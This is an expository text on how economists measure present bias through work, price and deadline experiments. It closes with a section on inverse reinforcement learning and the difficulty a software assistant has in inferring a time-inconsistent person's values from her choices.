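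| What she learns by the earlier date | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both burdens, independent and equally uncertain | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Only the later burden is news | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Only today's burden is news | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Today's burden is news and tells her that the later one will differ from normal even more | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| Today's burden is news and tells her that the later one will differ from normal about half as much | 0.56 | 0.15 |

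The estimates differ because the burden in this example is a little below average on most days and far above it on a few. If only today's burden is new information, today usually turns out easier than she expected, and a consistent person would usually do more than half of the work today. She does less than half, so her bias must be stronger than 0.82 suggests. If only the later burden is new information, the later date usually turns out easier than she expected. This gives her a good reason to leave some work for it, so less of the delay is due to bias.

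In the fourth row, an easy day today means the later date will probably be easier still. A consistent person would then usually do less than 45 percent of the work today, so someone who does 45 percent must be giving extra weight to the future.

These assumptions are all fairly ordinary. A student may have known next week's exam timetable in advance but not how tired she would be today, or she may have known that today would be free and learned only now that next week is full. An experimenter rarely knows which is true of a given subject, and the answer may differ between subjects.

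Strack and Taubinsky find that the real data of Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger are consistent with any β between 0.66 and 1.12 if the burdens can shift unpredictably. They calculated this range after leaving out the most extreme 20 percent of the individual estimates. It includes a strong present bias, no bias and a mild bias toward the future.

Observing when people do a chore is even less informative. In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019), Heidhues and Strack consider someone who has to finish a task by a deadline, such as the man with the tax return, and whose costs and benefits of doing it vary from day to day. A researcher who doesn't know how they vary can't infer anything about β or δ from the completion dates. A man who files at the last minute may be a naive procrastinator, or he may have sensibly waited for a free afternoon and never had one.

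### How much of the variation is passing

All this would matter little if circumstances hardly changed between the two choices. One way to check is to run the experiment twice with the same people. If a person's reversals came only from a fixed β, they should be the same size both times.

For *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger ran home grocery deliveries in which people chose food in advance and could change the order when it arrived. People's tendency to switch to less healthy food was correlated across two rounds of these choices, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.33. Strack and Taubinsky square these figures and conclude that stable differences between people explain 4 to 11 percent of the variation in how they revised their orders.

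They calculate a correlation of −0.08 among 80 subjects in the work experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, which also had two rounds. The upper end of the confidence interval is 0.15, so by the same method stable differences explain at most about 2 percent of the variation. The subjects' advance and revised divisions of the work had correlations of 0.76 in one round and 0.83 in the other, so they weren't answering at random.

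Squaring the correlations probably understates the stable part. The square measures how much of one round's variation the other round predicts. If each round reflects a lasting trait plus unrelated passing influences that are equally large in both rounds, the trait's share of the variation is the correlation itself, or 20 to 33 percent for the groceries and up to 15 percent for the work. Most of the variation would still come from the passing influences.

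Present bias can also be strong even if stable differences between people explain only a small share of the variation. If everybody had a β of 0.8, everybody would be biased, but differences in β would explain none of the variation. The small share does mean that a person who reverses more than others in one week isn't necessarily more biased than they are.

### Why the direction of the reversals still matters

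The theorem doesn't show that people are consistent, and Strack and Taubinsky don't think it does. They point out that in most studies the reversals go toward the more immediately gratifying option, which they think is unlikely to be due to coincidence or selective publication.

Passing circumstances alone could also produce lopsided reversals in the other direction. Suppose people mildly preferred fruit on most days but occasionally had an overwhelming craving for chocolate. They would order chocolate in advance to be safe, then usually switch to fruit. If varying tastes were the whole explanation, we would expect a fair number of experiments to show this. Present bias predicts reversals in one direction only. The repeated pattern across food, work and entertainment is therefore evidence for it, even though each experiment on its own fits a population of consistent people.

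The pattern is also evidence for anything else that has the same effect. For example, people who overestimate in advance how much work they will feel like doing will also put work off when the day comes. Strack and Taubinsky don't count these people as consistent, because their forecasts are wrong, but experiments that compare advance and later choices can't distinguish them from consistent people either.

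Keeping circumstances constant makes a reversal much more informative. If the woman at the canteen had the same breakfast every Friday and chips were always worth 6 to her, a β of 0.7 would make her go back on her order every week, which no consistent woman would do.

When circumstances vary, it helps to record them and let her place an order for each. Suppose that on some Fridays she has eaten only a piece of toast, and chips then give her 7 units of pleasure. Whether or not she has a present bias, she will write on Monday that she wants salad on toast days, because 7 is less than 8. When a toast day comes, she still wants salad if she has no bias. If her β is 0.7, she compares 7 with 5.6 and asks for chips, contradicting an order in which she had already taken her hunger into account.

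It is hard to list every relevant circumstance. A form can include a question about breakfast, but she may also want chips because the lettuce looks old or because she has had bad news. A researcher could instead ask her, on Monday and again on Friday, how much she would pay to have one lunch instead of the other. Her answers would show how strongly she feels on each day, which a ranking does not show.

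## Measuring the strength of present bias

On Monday, someone asks the woman at the canteen how much she would pay, out of money she will receive in a year, to have salad instead of chips on Friday. On Friday, just before lunch, someone asks her again. For simplicity, let each dollar of that money be worth one unit of utility to her.

Chips again give her 8.4 units of pleasure on the one Friday in four when she has missed breakfast and 5.2 on the others, and they always do 8 units of damage. If she has no present bias, she offers $2 for the salad on Monday. On Friday she offers $2.80 for the salad if she has eaten breakfast, and $0.40 for the chips if she hasn't. The salad is therefore worth 0.75 × 2.80 − 0.25 × 0.40 = $2 to her on average, the same as her Monday offer.

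If her β is 0.7, she also offers $2 on Monday, because the pleasure, the damage and the money are all in the future and β reduces them equally. On Friday it reduces the damage and the money but not the pleasure. On an ordinary Friday the salad is 0.4 units ahead. A later dollar counts for only 0.7 units, so she offers 0.4/0.7 = $0.57 for the salad. On a hungry Friday the chips are 2.8 units ahead, and she would pay $4 for them. The salad's average price falls to 0.75 × 0.57 − 0.25 × 4 = −$0.57.

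Her lunches are the same with or without the bias, but her prices differ.

### Why prices help

Strack and Taubinsky, who call this "pricing out" an option, illustrate the method with a variation on Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment. In advance, a person would give up $1 of later money to get the healthy snack. On the day, there is an 80 percent chance that she would give up $1 to get the unhealthy snack instead, and a 20 percent chance that she feels gorged and would give up $5 to get the healthy one. On average, the healthy snack is then worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more to her than the unhealthy one. A consistent person who knew these chances would have offered $0.20 in advance, but she offered $1.

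If a researcher knew only her rankings, he could think she orders the healthy snack in case she has a rare but very strong wish for it. Once she has put a price of $5 on that wish, he can no longer assume it is stronger than that.

The researcher also doesn't need to know what she learned between the two dates. A consistent person's advance price equals the average of her later prices, whether the news was about her breakfast, her mood or both. But with the divided work, the estimate of β depended heavily on what he assumed about the news.

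### From two prices to β

A snack has a taste now and effects on health later, and present bias changes the weight of only the taste relative to later money, so dividing $0.20 by $1 does not give β. At the canteen the same division would give −0.57/2, a negative number, which β cannot be. The gap between the woman's two prices, $2.57, equals 6 × (1/β − 1), where 6 is the average immediate pleasure of the chips. A researcher who doesn't know that average can tell from the snack prices that the person is inconsistent, but can't calculate how biased she is.

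Unpleasant work is easier to deal with because the whole cost falls on the day. Suppose a student can do an hour of dull typing for a wage that she will receive weeks later. Let c be how unpleasant the hour turns out to be, measured in later dollars. In advance, the hour and the wage are both in the future, so β multiplies both and cancels out, and she asks for a wage equal to the average of c. On the day, she bears c in full, while β still reduces the wage. She agrees only if β × wage is at least c, so she asks for c/β. Her average wage on the day is therefore the average of c divided by β, and

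β = wage she asks for in advance ÷ average wage she asks for on the day

Suppose that when she is asked in advance, she wants $10. On the day, she wants $8 half of the time, when she is fresh, and $17 the other half, when she is tired. The average on the day is $12.50, so her β is 10/12.5 = 0.8. The amounts have to be averaged before dividing. A researcher who calculated a ratio for each kind of day would get 1.25 and 0.59, and the average of those, 0.92, understates the bias by more than half.

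The formula depends on several assumptions:

- A later dollar is worth the same to her whether or not she does the work, and whether she is fresh or tired.
- She learns nothing between the two dates that changes what later money is worth to her.
- The researcher knows how her utility rises with the amount. For small sums, a straight line is usually close enough.
- The offers cover a wide enough range to include a wage at which she is indifferent.
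- The whole cost of the work falls on the day she does it.
- Her expectations in advance are correct on average.

Strack and Taubinsky point out that work due in a year's time could replace money as the yardstick, since a person rarely learns anything within a week that changes how she expects to feel about that work. The two dates on which she is asked need to be close together, and the yardstick needs to be far from both. Large payments due soon would be a bad yardstick for someone with an unsteady income, like the Nigerian farmers who lost most of their savings between one interview and the next.

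The assumption about expectations is harder to satisfy. Someone who always underestimates how tired she will be also asks for too little in advance and more on the day. A researcher using the formula would count her optimism as present bias.

### Greek letters and Tetris

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) did not use this formula in *Working Over Time*, the best-known attempt to measure β with work instead of money. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks of deliberately pointless tasks. Each task took a little under a minute and involved either transcribing a row of blurry Greek letters or clearing four rows in Tetris.

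In the first week, subjects divided tasks between the second and third weeks at five exchange rates, with each task in the second week replacing between half a task and one and a half tasks in the third. In the second week they divided the tasks again, without seeing their earlier answers. Everyone who completed the experiment received $100 in the seventh week, so the choices affected when subjects worked but not what they earned. Subjects also had to do ten tasks of each kind every week before choosing. This kept them about equally tired each time they chose, and it meant they couldn't avoid the bother of logging in by moving all the work to one week.

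The 80 subjects in the analysis gave the second week an average of 26.6 tasks when they planned ahead, then cut this to 24.1 when that week came. To turn the cut into a β, the researchers needed to know how quickly extra work became unpleasant, which they worked out from the rates of exchange. They estimated β at 0.90 for the Greek letters, 0.88 for Tetris and 0.89 for both together.

The same people also divided $20 between dates three or six weeks apart, and they received any immediate payment in cash in the laboratory. Their β for money was 0.97. When the researchers used only the three-week delays, it was 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. The bias was significantly stronger for work than for money, and a subject's β for work was almost uncorrelated with her β for money (−0.05).

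A likely reason is that people don't treat a payment as a pleasure in itself. *Judging Experimental Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency* (Sprenger 2015) explains that choices about dated money can reveal a person's patience only if subjects ignore that they could borrow or save elsewhere, don't adjust their other spending, and trust the experimenter equally at both dates. A subject who thinks of her bank account should put the whole $20 on whichever date gives her more after interest. In the Berkeley experiment, 86 percent of choices about money were all-or-nothing, compared with 31 percent of those about work.

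Sprenger doesn't dismiss the money experiments altogether, because their estimates sometimes predict how people behave with real debts. Still, they are a poor test of temptation, largely because money's worth to a person changes little with how she feels that day. That stability also makes money useful as a unit of measurement.

Some evidence suggests that the estimates for work capture a real difference between people. In the fourth week, Augenblick and colleagues offered subjects a 90 percent chance, instead of 10 percent, that their advance choices would be the ones to count. When this cost nothing, 59 percent accepted. Those who accepted had earlier cut their immediate work by 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 for those who declined. But hardly anyone would pay even 25 cents for the higher chance, and according to Sprenger, the measures of inconsistency explained only about 5 percent of the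 variation in who wanted it.

### Why the work estimate leaves so much open

The Berkeley experiment compares this week's work with next week's work, and next week can turn out differently from what a person expected. Because of this, Strack and Taubinsky give a range of possible values of present bias for these data, from 0.66 to 1.12.

Suppose that when a subject plans, she expects the same burden in both weeks, and call it 1. On the day, the burden of working now is a, and the burden she expects next week is b. Her new division of the work reflects β × b/a, which a researcher who ignores these changes takes as his estimate of β. If he could weight each day's estimate by that day's a, the average would be exactly β, because the a's would cancel and b is 1 on average. But he observes neither a nor b, so he knows only that β is some weighted average of the estimates and lies somewhere between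 the lowest and the highest.

Say he finds 0.7 on half of the days and 1.1 on the other half. Then β is about 0.86 if only the current week's burden varies, and 0.9 if only the following week's does. But perhaps the days with 0.7 are the ones when both weeks turned out to be very busy. If a is 1.9 on those days and 0.1 on the others, β is 0.72.

Strack and Taubinsky apply this reasoning to the individual estimates from Berkeley, and their range is wide because those estimates vary a lot. The figure of 0.89 is right if surprises about the two weeks are independent and equally large. That is a reasonable guess about students in the middle of a term, but the experiment offers no way to check it.

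### Wages for work now or later

*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) came closer to satisfying the assumptions. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on different future dates. They wanted to do 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks immediately than on any future date, and the researchers estimated a β of 0.83. With that β, a person who would do an extra task next week for a dollar wants about $1.20 to do it now.

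The β implied by an 11 percent cut in the number of tasks depends on how quickly the work becomes unpleasant. If the unpleasantness of doing e tasks grows as e², the cut implies a β of 0.89. If it grows as e^2.6, the same cut implies a β of 0.83, because each further task is so much worse than the last that people cut back less for a given β. Offering a range of wages helps to estimate how quickly the work becomes unpleasant, because it shows how many more tasks people accept when the pay rises.

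This experiment uses small amounts of money, paid later, as its measure. A participant who has slept badly may find typing harder, but the value of a few dollars next month hardly changes. The burden of the typing falls entirely on the day it is done. Strack and Taubinsky therefore consider the conditions for measuring β plausible here, but not in the Berkeley experiment.

The comparison with future dates is also evidence against a lasting change of taste. If participants had come to hate transcription, they should have chosen fewer tasks for later weeks too. This is the same test as asking the woman at the canteen on Friday what she wants next Friday.

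Augenblick and Rabin's experiment doesn't rule out optimism, however. Some participants may have thought every week that they would have more energy the next. The experiment also asked people to predict how much work they would later choose, and compared these predictions with their actual choices. Participants failed to predict most of their bias. One version of *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* put the share they predicted at 9 to 18 percent, so a person with a β of 0.83 would expect it to be about 0.97 or 0.98 in future. People who are almost naive about a present bias would make this mistake, but people who overestimate their future energy would also predict more work than they later choose.

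The same version reports projection bias. Participants wanted to do 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks depending on the state they were in when they chose. So participants showed at least one kind of forecasting error as well as present bias.

Calculating how much people know about their own bias also requires assuming that they have, and expect to have, the same present bias about money as about work. The two differed considerably at Berkeley, so the β of 0.83 deserves more confidence than the figures for self-knowledge.

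### Pooling the estimates

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) combined the results of many experiments in which people divide money or work between dates. Studies using money often found no statistically significant present bias on average, while studies using effort tended to find a lower β that differed significantly from 1. Averages of published estimates can mislead if researchers are more likely to write up a clear bias than a β of 1. Imai and his coauthors examined this selective reporting, and Strack and Taubinsky cite their conclusion that it was modest in the effort studies.

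So the difference between work and money is not specific to Berkeley, and selective reporting probably explains little of the present bias found in work. But the pooled studies mostly rely on the same equation, which assumes that surprises about the earlier and later dates balance out. If they usually don't, the estimates are all wrong in the same direction, and averaging them does not remove the error.

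These experiments may also understate the bias, because Reddinger (2025) finds it is much stronger when a choice is sure to count. At Berkeley, subjects made ten choices on the day, and there was a 90 percent chance that one of them would count, so each choice had only a 9 percent chance of affecting how much work the person did that afternoon. By contrast, a student who decides to start an essay will certainly have to write it. If Reddinger is right, her β for the essay is lower than 0.89.

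Together, the experiments make a β somewhat below 0.9 a sensible guess for dull work that people choose under laboratory conditions. It would be rash to assume the same β for the woman choosing between chips and salad. If chips were always worth 6 to her, she would give in only with a β below 0.75, so a β of 0.83 would mean she keeps to her salad. But nobody has shown that she resists food as well as people resist putting off typing.

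### What ordinary behavior reveals

Outside the laboratory, people rarely say how much money an option is worth to them. Economists who study saving, health care or shopping usually observe only what people do from one period to the next. They fit models in which each choice gives immediate utility and also affects the future, and they want to estimate the utilities, β and δ together.

In the standard version of these models, the logarithm of the odds that a gym member goes on a given day equals the immediate utility of exercising plus βδ times its benefit in the next period. If she goes on half of all days, her odds are even and the logarithm is 0. If the later benefit is worth 10, the immediate utility must be −10 when βδ is 1 and −5 when βδ is 0.5. Both cases fit her attendance perfectly, so she may be patient and strongly dislike exercising, or present-biased and dislike it less.

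Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that an exponential discounter's choices alone don't identify the discount factor, and Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov prove the corresponding result for present bias in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. For any β and δ, one can find utilities that fit all the choices exactly by working backwards from the last period. That period has no future, so one can infer its utilities directly from people's choices. Choices in the period before depend on the immediate utility plus the discounted value of the future. Since the final utilities and the discount factors are already fixed, one can calculate that discounted value and subtract it to get the immediate utility. Repeating this step back to the first period gives the remaining utilities. A program that tries to learn a person's reward function from such choices faces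 the same difficulty.

To estimate βδ, an economist needs an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that something affects the future consequences of a choice without affecting its immediate utility. Suppose the member's insurer begins to reward each visit with a payment in the next period that is worth 2 units to her. If the logarithm of her odds of visiting rises by 1.3, βδ is 1.3/2 = 0.65. This calculation would be wrong if the payment changed how she felt while exercising, for example if she enjoyed her workouts more because she felt she was earning something.

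This gives the product of β and δ. To separate them, the economist needs another restriction, such as a similar reward that arrives two periods later and so has weight βδ². If that reward raises the logarithm of her odds by 1.2, δ is 0.92 and β is 0.70. But a small error in the 1.2 greatly affects the estimate of β, which would be 0.77 if the figure were 1.1 and 0.65 if it were 1.3.

This imprecision also arises more generally. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov find that two exclusion restrictions usually reduce the possibilities to a finite number of pairs of β and δ. The product βδ can then be estimated fairly precisely, but β and δ separately cannot, because they play largely interchangeable roles in the equations. Simulations of a simple three-period model show the same pattern. The proof also assumes that people are sophisticated, but participants in the typing experiment did not seem to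 know themselves that well.

Present bias is easy to measure incorrectly. Fang and Wang (2015) used exclusion restrictions to study present bias in women's decisions about mammograms, allowing for partial naivety. According to Abbring and colleagues, a later analysis showed that the main proof behind Fang and Wang's method was incorrect, although the model may still be identified.

Abbring and colleagues suspect that exclusion restrictions are the wrong tool because they have little to do with reversals, the most distinctive sign of present bias. They suggest using people's demand for commitment instead. This would add new information, but it calls for caution because some of the gym members accepted contracts both for more visits and for fewer.

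### When people finish a task

Deadlines seem more promising for measuring present bias, since present-biased people are expected to put things off, but a person may also delay in case an easier day comes. The value of keeping that chance open is called the *option value* of waiting. Heidhues and Strack cite a study by Brown and Previtero that classified employees as procrastinators if they chose their health plan close to the deadline, though some of them may have been waiting for an easier day.

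Suppose the man with the tax return has two days left, and an observer knows from many years of watching him that he files on the first day 20 percent of the time. The observer can't tell from this whether the man is present-biased. He may be consistent, with filing costing him 1 on a fifth of days and 4 on the rest. Waiting until the second day then costs 3.4 on average, so he files on the first day only if the cost is 1. Or he may have a β of 0.7, with filing costing him 1 on a fifth of days, 3 on three fifths and 6 on the remaining fifth. Waiting then costs 3.2 on average, which he weighs as 2.24, so he again files on the first day only if the cost is 1. A consistent man with this second set of costs would also file when the cost was 3, and so would file on the first day 80 percent of the time.

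Heidhues and Strack prove that this works for any number of days. To help the observer, they assume that the costs and benefits come from the same distribution every day and that he knows the exact probability of completion on each day. Everyone with quasi-hyperbolic preferences then becomes more likely to finish as the deadline approaches. For any such rising pattern and any β and δ, some distribution of costs and benefits produces the pattern if the person is either sophisticated or completely naive, so a rush at the deadline is not evidence of present bias.

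Researchers often get around this by assuming a particular shape for the distribution, such as a bell curve. In an example by Heidhues and Strack, the person has no present bias (β = 1), and the true distribution is uniform, meaning that every value within a range is equally likely. They then estimate β while wrongly assuming one of several other common shapes. Even with the correct δ, mean and variance, the estimates of β range from 0.56 to 0.82, depending on the assumed shape and on whether the person is assumed to be naive or sophisticated. Some of the wrong models fit so well that a researcher would hardly notice the mistake in real data.

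If costs and benefits come from the same distribution every day, a person with quasi-hyperbolic preferences never wants an earlier deadline, however sophisticated she is. If the task is unpleasant, for example, an extra day lets her skip the first day and then face the same problem she would have had under the shorter deadline, a day later. This complicates the evidence on commitment, because students who set themselves early deadlines must either expect their circumstances to change or have some other kind of preference.

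An economist can also use prices to gauge present bias by asking the man each day what he would pay to have somebody file his return immediately, with no effort on his part. The value of waiting should drop quickly as the remaining days run out if he has been waiting for an easy day, and more slowly if he has been waiting because of present bias. For a sophisticated person, Heidhues and Strack work out exactly which values of β fit a given series of prices. In their example, five days of prices narrow β down very little. Twenty days are enough to determine it closely if the economist already knows that δ is 1, though few taxpayers would agree to answer the question for that long.

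| Data | Assumption needed | What a researcher can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Division of work, in advance and on the day | Surprises about the two dates are independent and equally large | β, about 0.89 at Berkeley. Without the assumption, anything from 0.66 to 1.12 |
| Prices for snacks, in advance and on the day | Later money keeps its worth, and expectations are correct | Whether the person is consistent, but not β |
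| Wages for work now and on later dates | The same, and the whole cost of the work falls on the day | β, about 0.83 in the typing experiment |
| Choices between earlier and later money | People trust the payments and ignore other chances to borrow, save or spend | β for money, usually close to 1 |
| Repeated choices in ordinary life | None | Nothing about β or δ |
| The same choices with exclusion restrictions | Something changes the future effects of a choice but not its immediate utility, and people foresee their bias | βδ fairly precisely, β and δ separately only roughly |
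| Dates on which people finish a task | The exact shape of the distribution of costs and benefits | β, but badly wrong if the shape is wrong |
| Finishing dates and daily prices for getting rid of the task | The distribution stays the same, δ is known, and people foresee their bias | β, closely if there are enough days |

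## Inferring values from inconsistent behaviour by machine

A software assistant that orders lunch for the woman at the canteen could ask her to name prices every Monday and Friday, but she would soon switch it off, so it usually has only a record of what she ordered and what she ate. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for inferring a person's values from such a record. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a program learns by trial and error to get a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

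Economists who estimate utilities from gym visits do nearly the same thing as researchers in inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that researchers in the two fields independently derived closely related formulas, and that in both fields many reward functions can fit the same behavior. This ambiguity doesn't always matter. In the largest published application they know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what travelers care about in a route, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. But people rarely resolve to take one route and later give in to another, so this application hardly tests whether the methods can interpret someone who goes back on a plan.

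### Assume, observe, invert

The method begins with an assumption about how choices follow from rewards. Usually the assumption is that a person tends to choose the better option but sometimes doesn't, and that mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. For two dishes, the formula is

probability of choosing chips = e^v / (e^v + 1)

where v is the value of the chips minus the value of the salad. If v is 0, she chooses chips half of the time, and if v is −2, she chooses them 12 percent of the time. The next step is to observe her choices. The program, or *learner*, then inverts the formula to find the v that makes those choices most probable. If she has chips on 12 days out of 100, v is about −2.

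Suppose she orders salad on ten Mondays and asks for chips on each of the ten Fridays. A learner that assumes consistent choice uses the same v for both days. If it starts with a v of −2, the first Friday looks like one of the mistakes she makes 12 percent of the time. But the probability of ten such mistakes in a row is less than one in a billion, so the learner has to revise v. The value that best fits all twenty choices is 0, which would mean that she doesn't care what she eats and chooses at random. If the programmer allows v to vary over time, the best fit would be that she acquires a taste for chips every Friday and loses it by Monday. And if the canteen records only the lunches she eats, not her Monday orders, v rises with every portion of chips, and the assistant will start ordering chips for her on Mondays too.

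A learner that allowed for present bias would do better. If her β is 0.7, v is −1.4 on Mondays and 0.4 on Fridays, as before. The formula then gives an 80 percent chance of salad on Mondays and a 60 percent chance of chips on Fridays. Under this model, her ten weeks of choices are almost 700 times as probable as if she chose at random.

According to Rawat and Rust, economists interpret the noise in the formula as circumstances the person knows about and the observer doesn't, such as a missed breakfast. In machine learning, it usually represents a direct preference for varying one's actions. The formula treats the noise in one choice as independent of the noise in the next, but present bias pushes in the same direction every Friday. So data from more Fridays only makes a learner with the wrong assumption more certain of the wrong answer.

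### Donuts and the vegetarian café

The idea of inferring a person's values and time inconsistency together goes back to Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They were worried about cases like a smoker who wishes he could quit, where a model could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

The simulated people in their model choose with noise, as in the formula above, and give an outcome d steps away the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kd). They may be naive or sophisticated, and may also have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed shop is open. For each of many combinations of utilities, beliefs, k, noise and type of planner, the program calculates how probable the observed behavior would be, and uses this to calculate how probable the combination is.

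Alice and Beth each walk through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical branches of a donut shop. Each place gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be pleasant at first and unpleasant afterwards. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the more distant donut branch, and stops there for a donut. This is a poor route whatever she wanted, because the other branch was closer to where she started. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop.

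A single walk like Alice's can put limits on how much she values the café. Suppose k is 1 and a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later. The nearer donut branch is two steps from the start, the other is three steps away, and the café is five. At the start, the nearer donut is worth 10/3 − 6/4, or about 1.8, and a café worth c on arrival is worth c/6, so a naive Alice heads for the café only if c is above 11. At the door of the second donut branch, the donut is worth 10 − 6/2 = 7 and the café is worth c/3, so she goes in only if c is below 21. Unless her choices are very noisy, her walk therefore implies that c is between 11 and 21. The donut is worth only 4 in total, so she values the café more, but not by enough to walk past the donuts.

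In another example, the program is given three walks by the same person. Two end at the donut shop, and one ends at the café after Beth's detour. The program calculates a 0.59 probability that this person prefers the café. The detour affects the result this much because someone who preferred donuts would have little reason to take it. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the walk to the café as noise.

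A probability of 0.59 is not far above even odds, and it depends on the programmer's prior assumptions. It would be higher if the programmer had assumed that high noise was less likely.

Evans and colleagues also showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54 percent thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly divided. In a separate experiment, 120 people first saw the person walk directly to the café twice. They then rated temptation as the best explanation for both Alice's donut and Beth's detour. Other people saw no earlier walks and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program also ranked temptation first only when it was given earlier walks.

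This comparison shows that the program reasons somewhat like people, but not that either is right. Nobody could check the answers, because the walker was a drawing and had no real tastes. Some people may have chosen the café because they think people should prefer vegetables to donuts. Evans and colleagues say that finding a standard other than human judgment is a priority for further work.

Predicting what real people will do next is a more objective test. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. The standard method assumes that people add up rewards over the whole task. Kim and colleagues instead let the number of steps people look ahead depend on the situation. This raised the share of correctly predicted actions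 from 55 to 65 percent for crossing the road and from 63 to 72 percent for highway driving. However, their inferred reward function was consistent with the standard method's. A more realistic assumption about how people plan can therefore improve predictions without changing what we conclude people value.

Their results suggest another explanation for the chips. Someone who doesn't think as far ahead as Saturday will take them, even if she would give Saturday full weight once she thought of it. She may also still be learning how chips affect her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people whose choices improve over time. It proves that some methods can reliably infer such people's values under certain assumptions, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

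### What unlimited observation leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove that a learner often cannot determine what a person values, even if it has unlimited data on her choices and knows exactly how she discounts the future, how noisy those choices are, and whether she is naive or sophisticated. They represent unlimited data by assuming that the learner knows how likely she is to take each action in every situation.

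A choice shows only differences in value as she weighs them at that moment. With a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1, losing 7 units on Friday and gaining 10 on Saturday cancel out for her. A programmer can therefore subtract 7 from the pleasure of eating chips and add 10 to their effect on Saturday without changing what she does on Fridays.

| | Friday | Saturday | Value on Friday | Plain sum | Value on Monday |
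|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips as a treat | 6 | −8 | 6 − 5.6 = 0.4 | −2 | −1.4 |
| Chips as a medicine | −1 | 2 | −1 + 1.4 = 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |

In the first row, chips are a familiar treat. In the second, they are slightly unpleasant to eat but do her good the next day. In both cases she asks for chips on about 60 percent of Fridays, so an observer can't tell which row is correct, however many Fridays they watch. But for a helper who weighs both days equally, salad is the better lunch if the first row is correct, and chips are better if the second is.

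Changes of this kind are called *potential shaping*. The programmer adds a bonus for reaching some situation and a penalty for leaving it, or the reverse, so that the two cancel out under the person's own discounting. For an exponential discounter, they cancel out whenever she considers them, so her best plan stays the same. Skalse and Abate define corresponding changes for naive and sophisticated people who discount in other ways. They prove that behavior determines the reward function only up to these changes.

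This becomes a problem when a helper wants to use the inferred rewards to find the best plan for her under different discounting, such as exponential discounting with a factor γ. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any true reward function, there is another that produces the same behavior but has a different best plan. The only exception is when the weight she gives to the next step, compared with now, equals γ. In the table, her weight is 0.7 and γ is 1, so the exception doesn't apply. The result holds in almost any environment where her actions affect what happens.

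An exponential discounter's behavior is ambiguous in the same way if someone judges her by a discount factor other than her own. But there is less reason to do that, because she ranks her options consistently over time by her own factor. The woman at the canteen weighs her options on Monday and again on Friday, and reaches different conclusions. A helper who wants to discount consistently on her behalf needs to know more about her rewards than her Friday behavior reveals.

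The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The learner knows what each action leads to, or how likely each result is. At the canteen, it would know that any effect of the chips comes on Saturday.
- Every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. Without a limit, hyperbolic weights such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity, and so can the value of a plan.
- The learner observes the person in one environment, where the same actions always have the same possible results.
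- The reward function can be anything at all.

The last assumption matters most in practice. Anyone who knows what chips are would dismiss the second row of the table. The theorem shows that a learner can't infer a person's values from her behaviour alone, but a learner may also know something about food and other people.

### What narrows the possibilities

Advance choices can distinguish the two rows, because the chips' Monday value differs between them. She would order chips on about 20 percent of Mondays in the first and 67 percent in the second. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the learner now also assumes that Friday's chips have the same reward whether she orders them on Monday or asks for them on the day. If the reward function could treat these as two different dishes, it would again fit everything. The assumption also fails if she unexpectedly misses breakfast.

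With that assumption, the learner can find out which lunch is better overall without knowing β. Suppose it infers from her choices that v is −1.4 on Mondays and 0.4 on Fridays. A β of 0.7 with a pleasure of 6 and damage of 8 fits these figures, and so does a β of 0.5 with a pleasure of 3.6 and damage of 6.4. The overall value of the chips is −2 in the first case and −2.8 in the second, so salad is better either way, as the negative v on Mondays already shows.

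Observing a person in different environments helps for a similar reason. Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, cite a proof that two suitably different environments can be enough to identify a noisy chooser's rewards. Like most earlier work, the proof requires the learner to know the person's exponential discount rate. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which an investor's complete plan reveals both her utilities and how she discounts. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, estimate the discount function from decisions in two simulated problems. In both models, however, the relative weights of future dates stay fixed from the outset, so the people modelled never go back on a plan. The methods can therefore handle unusual discounting, but not yet reversals like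 the woman's on Fridays.

Sometimes a machine has to change a person's situation to learn what they value. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns how well each one turns out. Suppose one man tries restaurants where 40 percent of meals are good. Another tries restaurants where 80 percent are good, but he overlooks half of the good meals. Both notice a good meal 40 percent of the time, so they learn the same things and make the same choices. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based only on such choices can identify the biased man better than chance.

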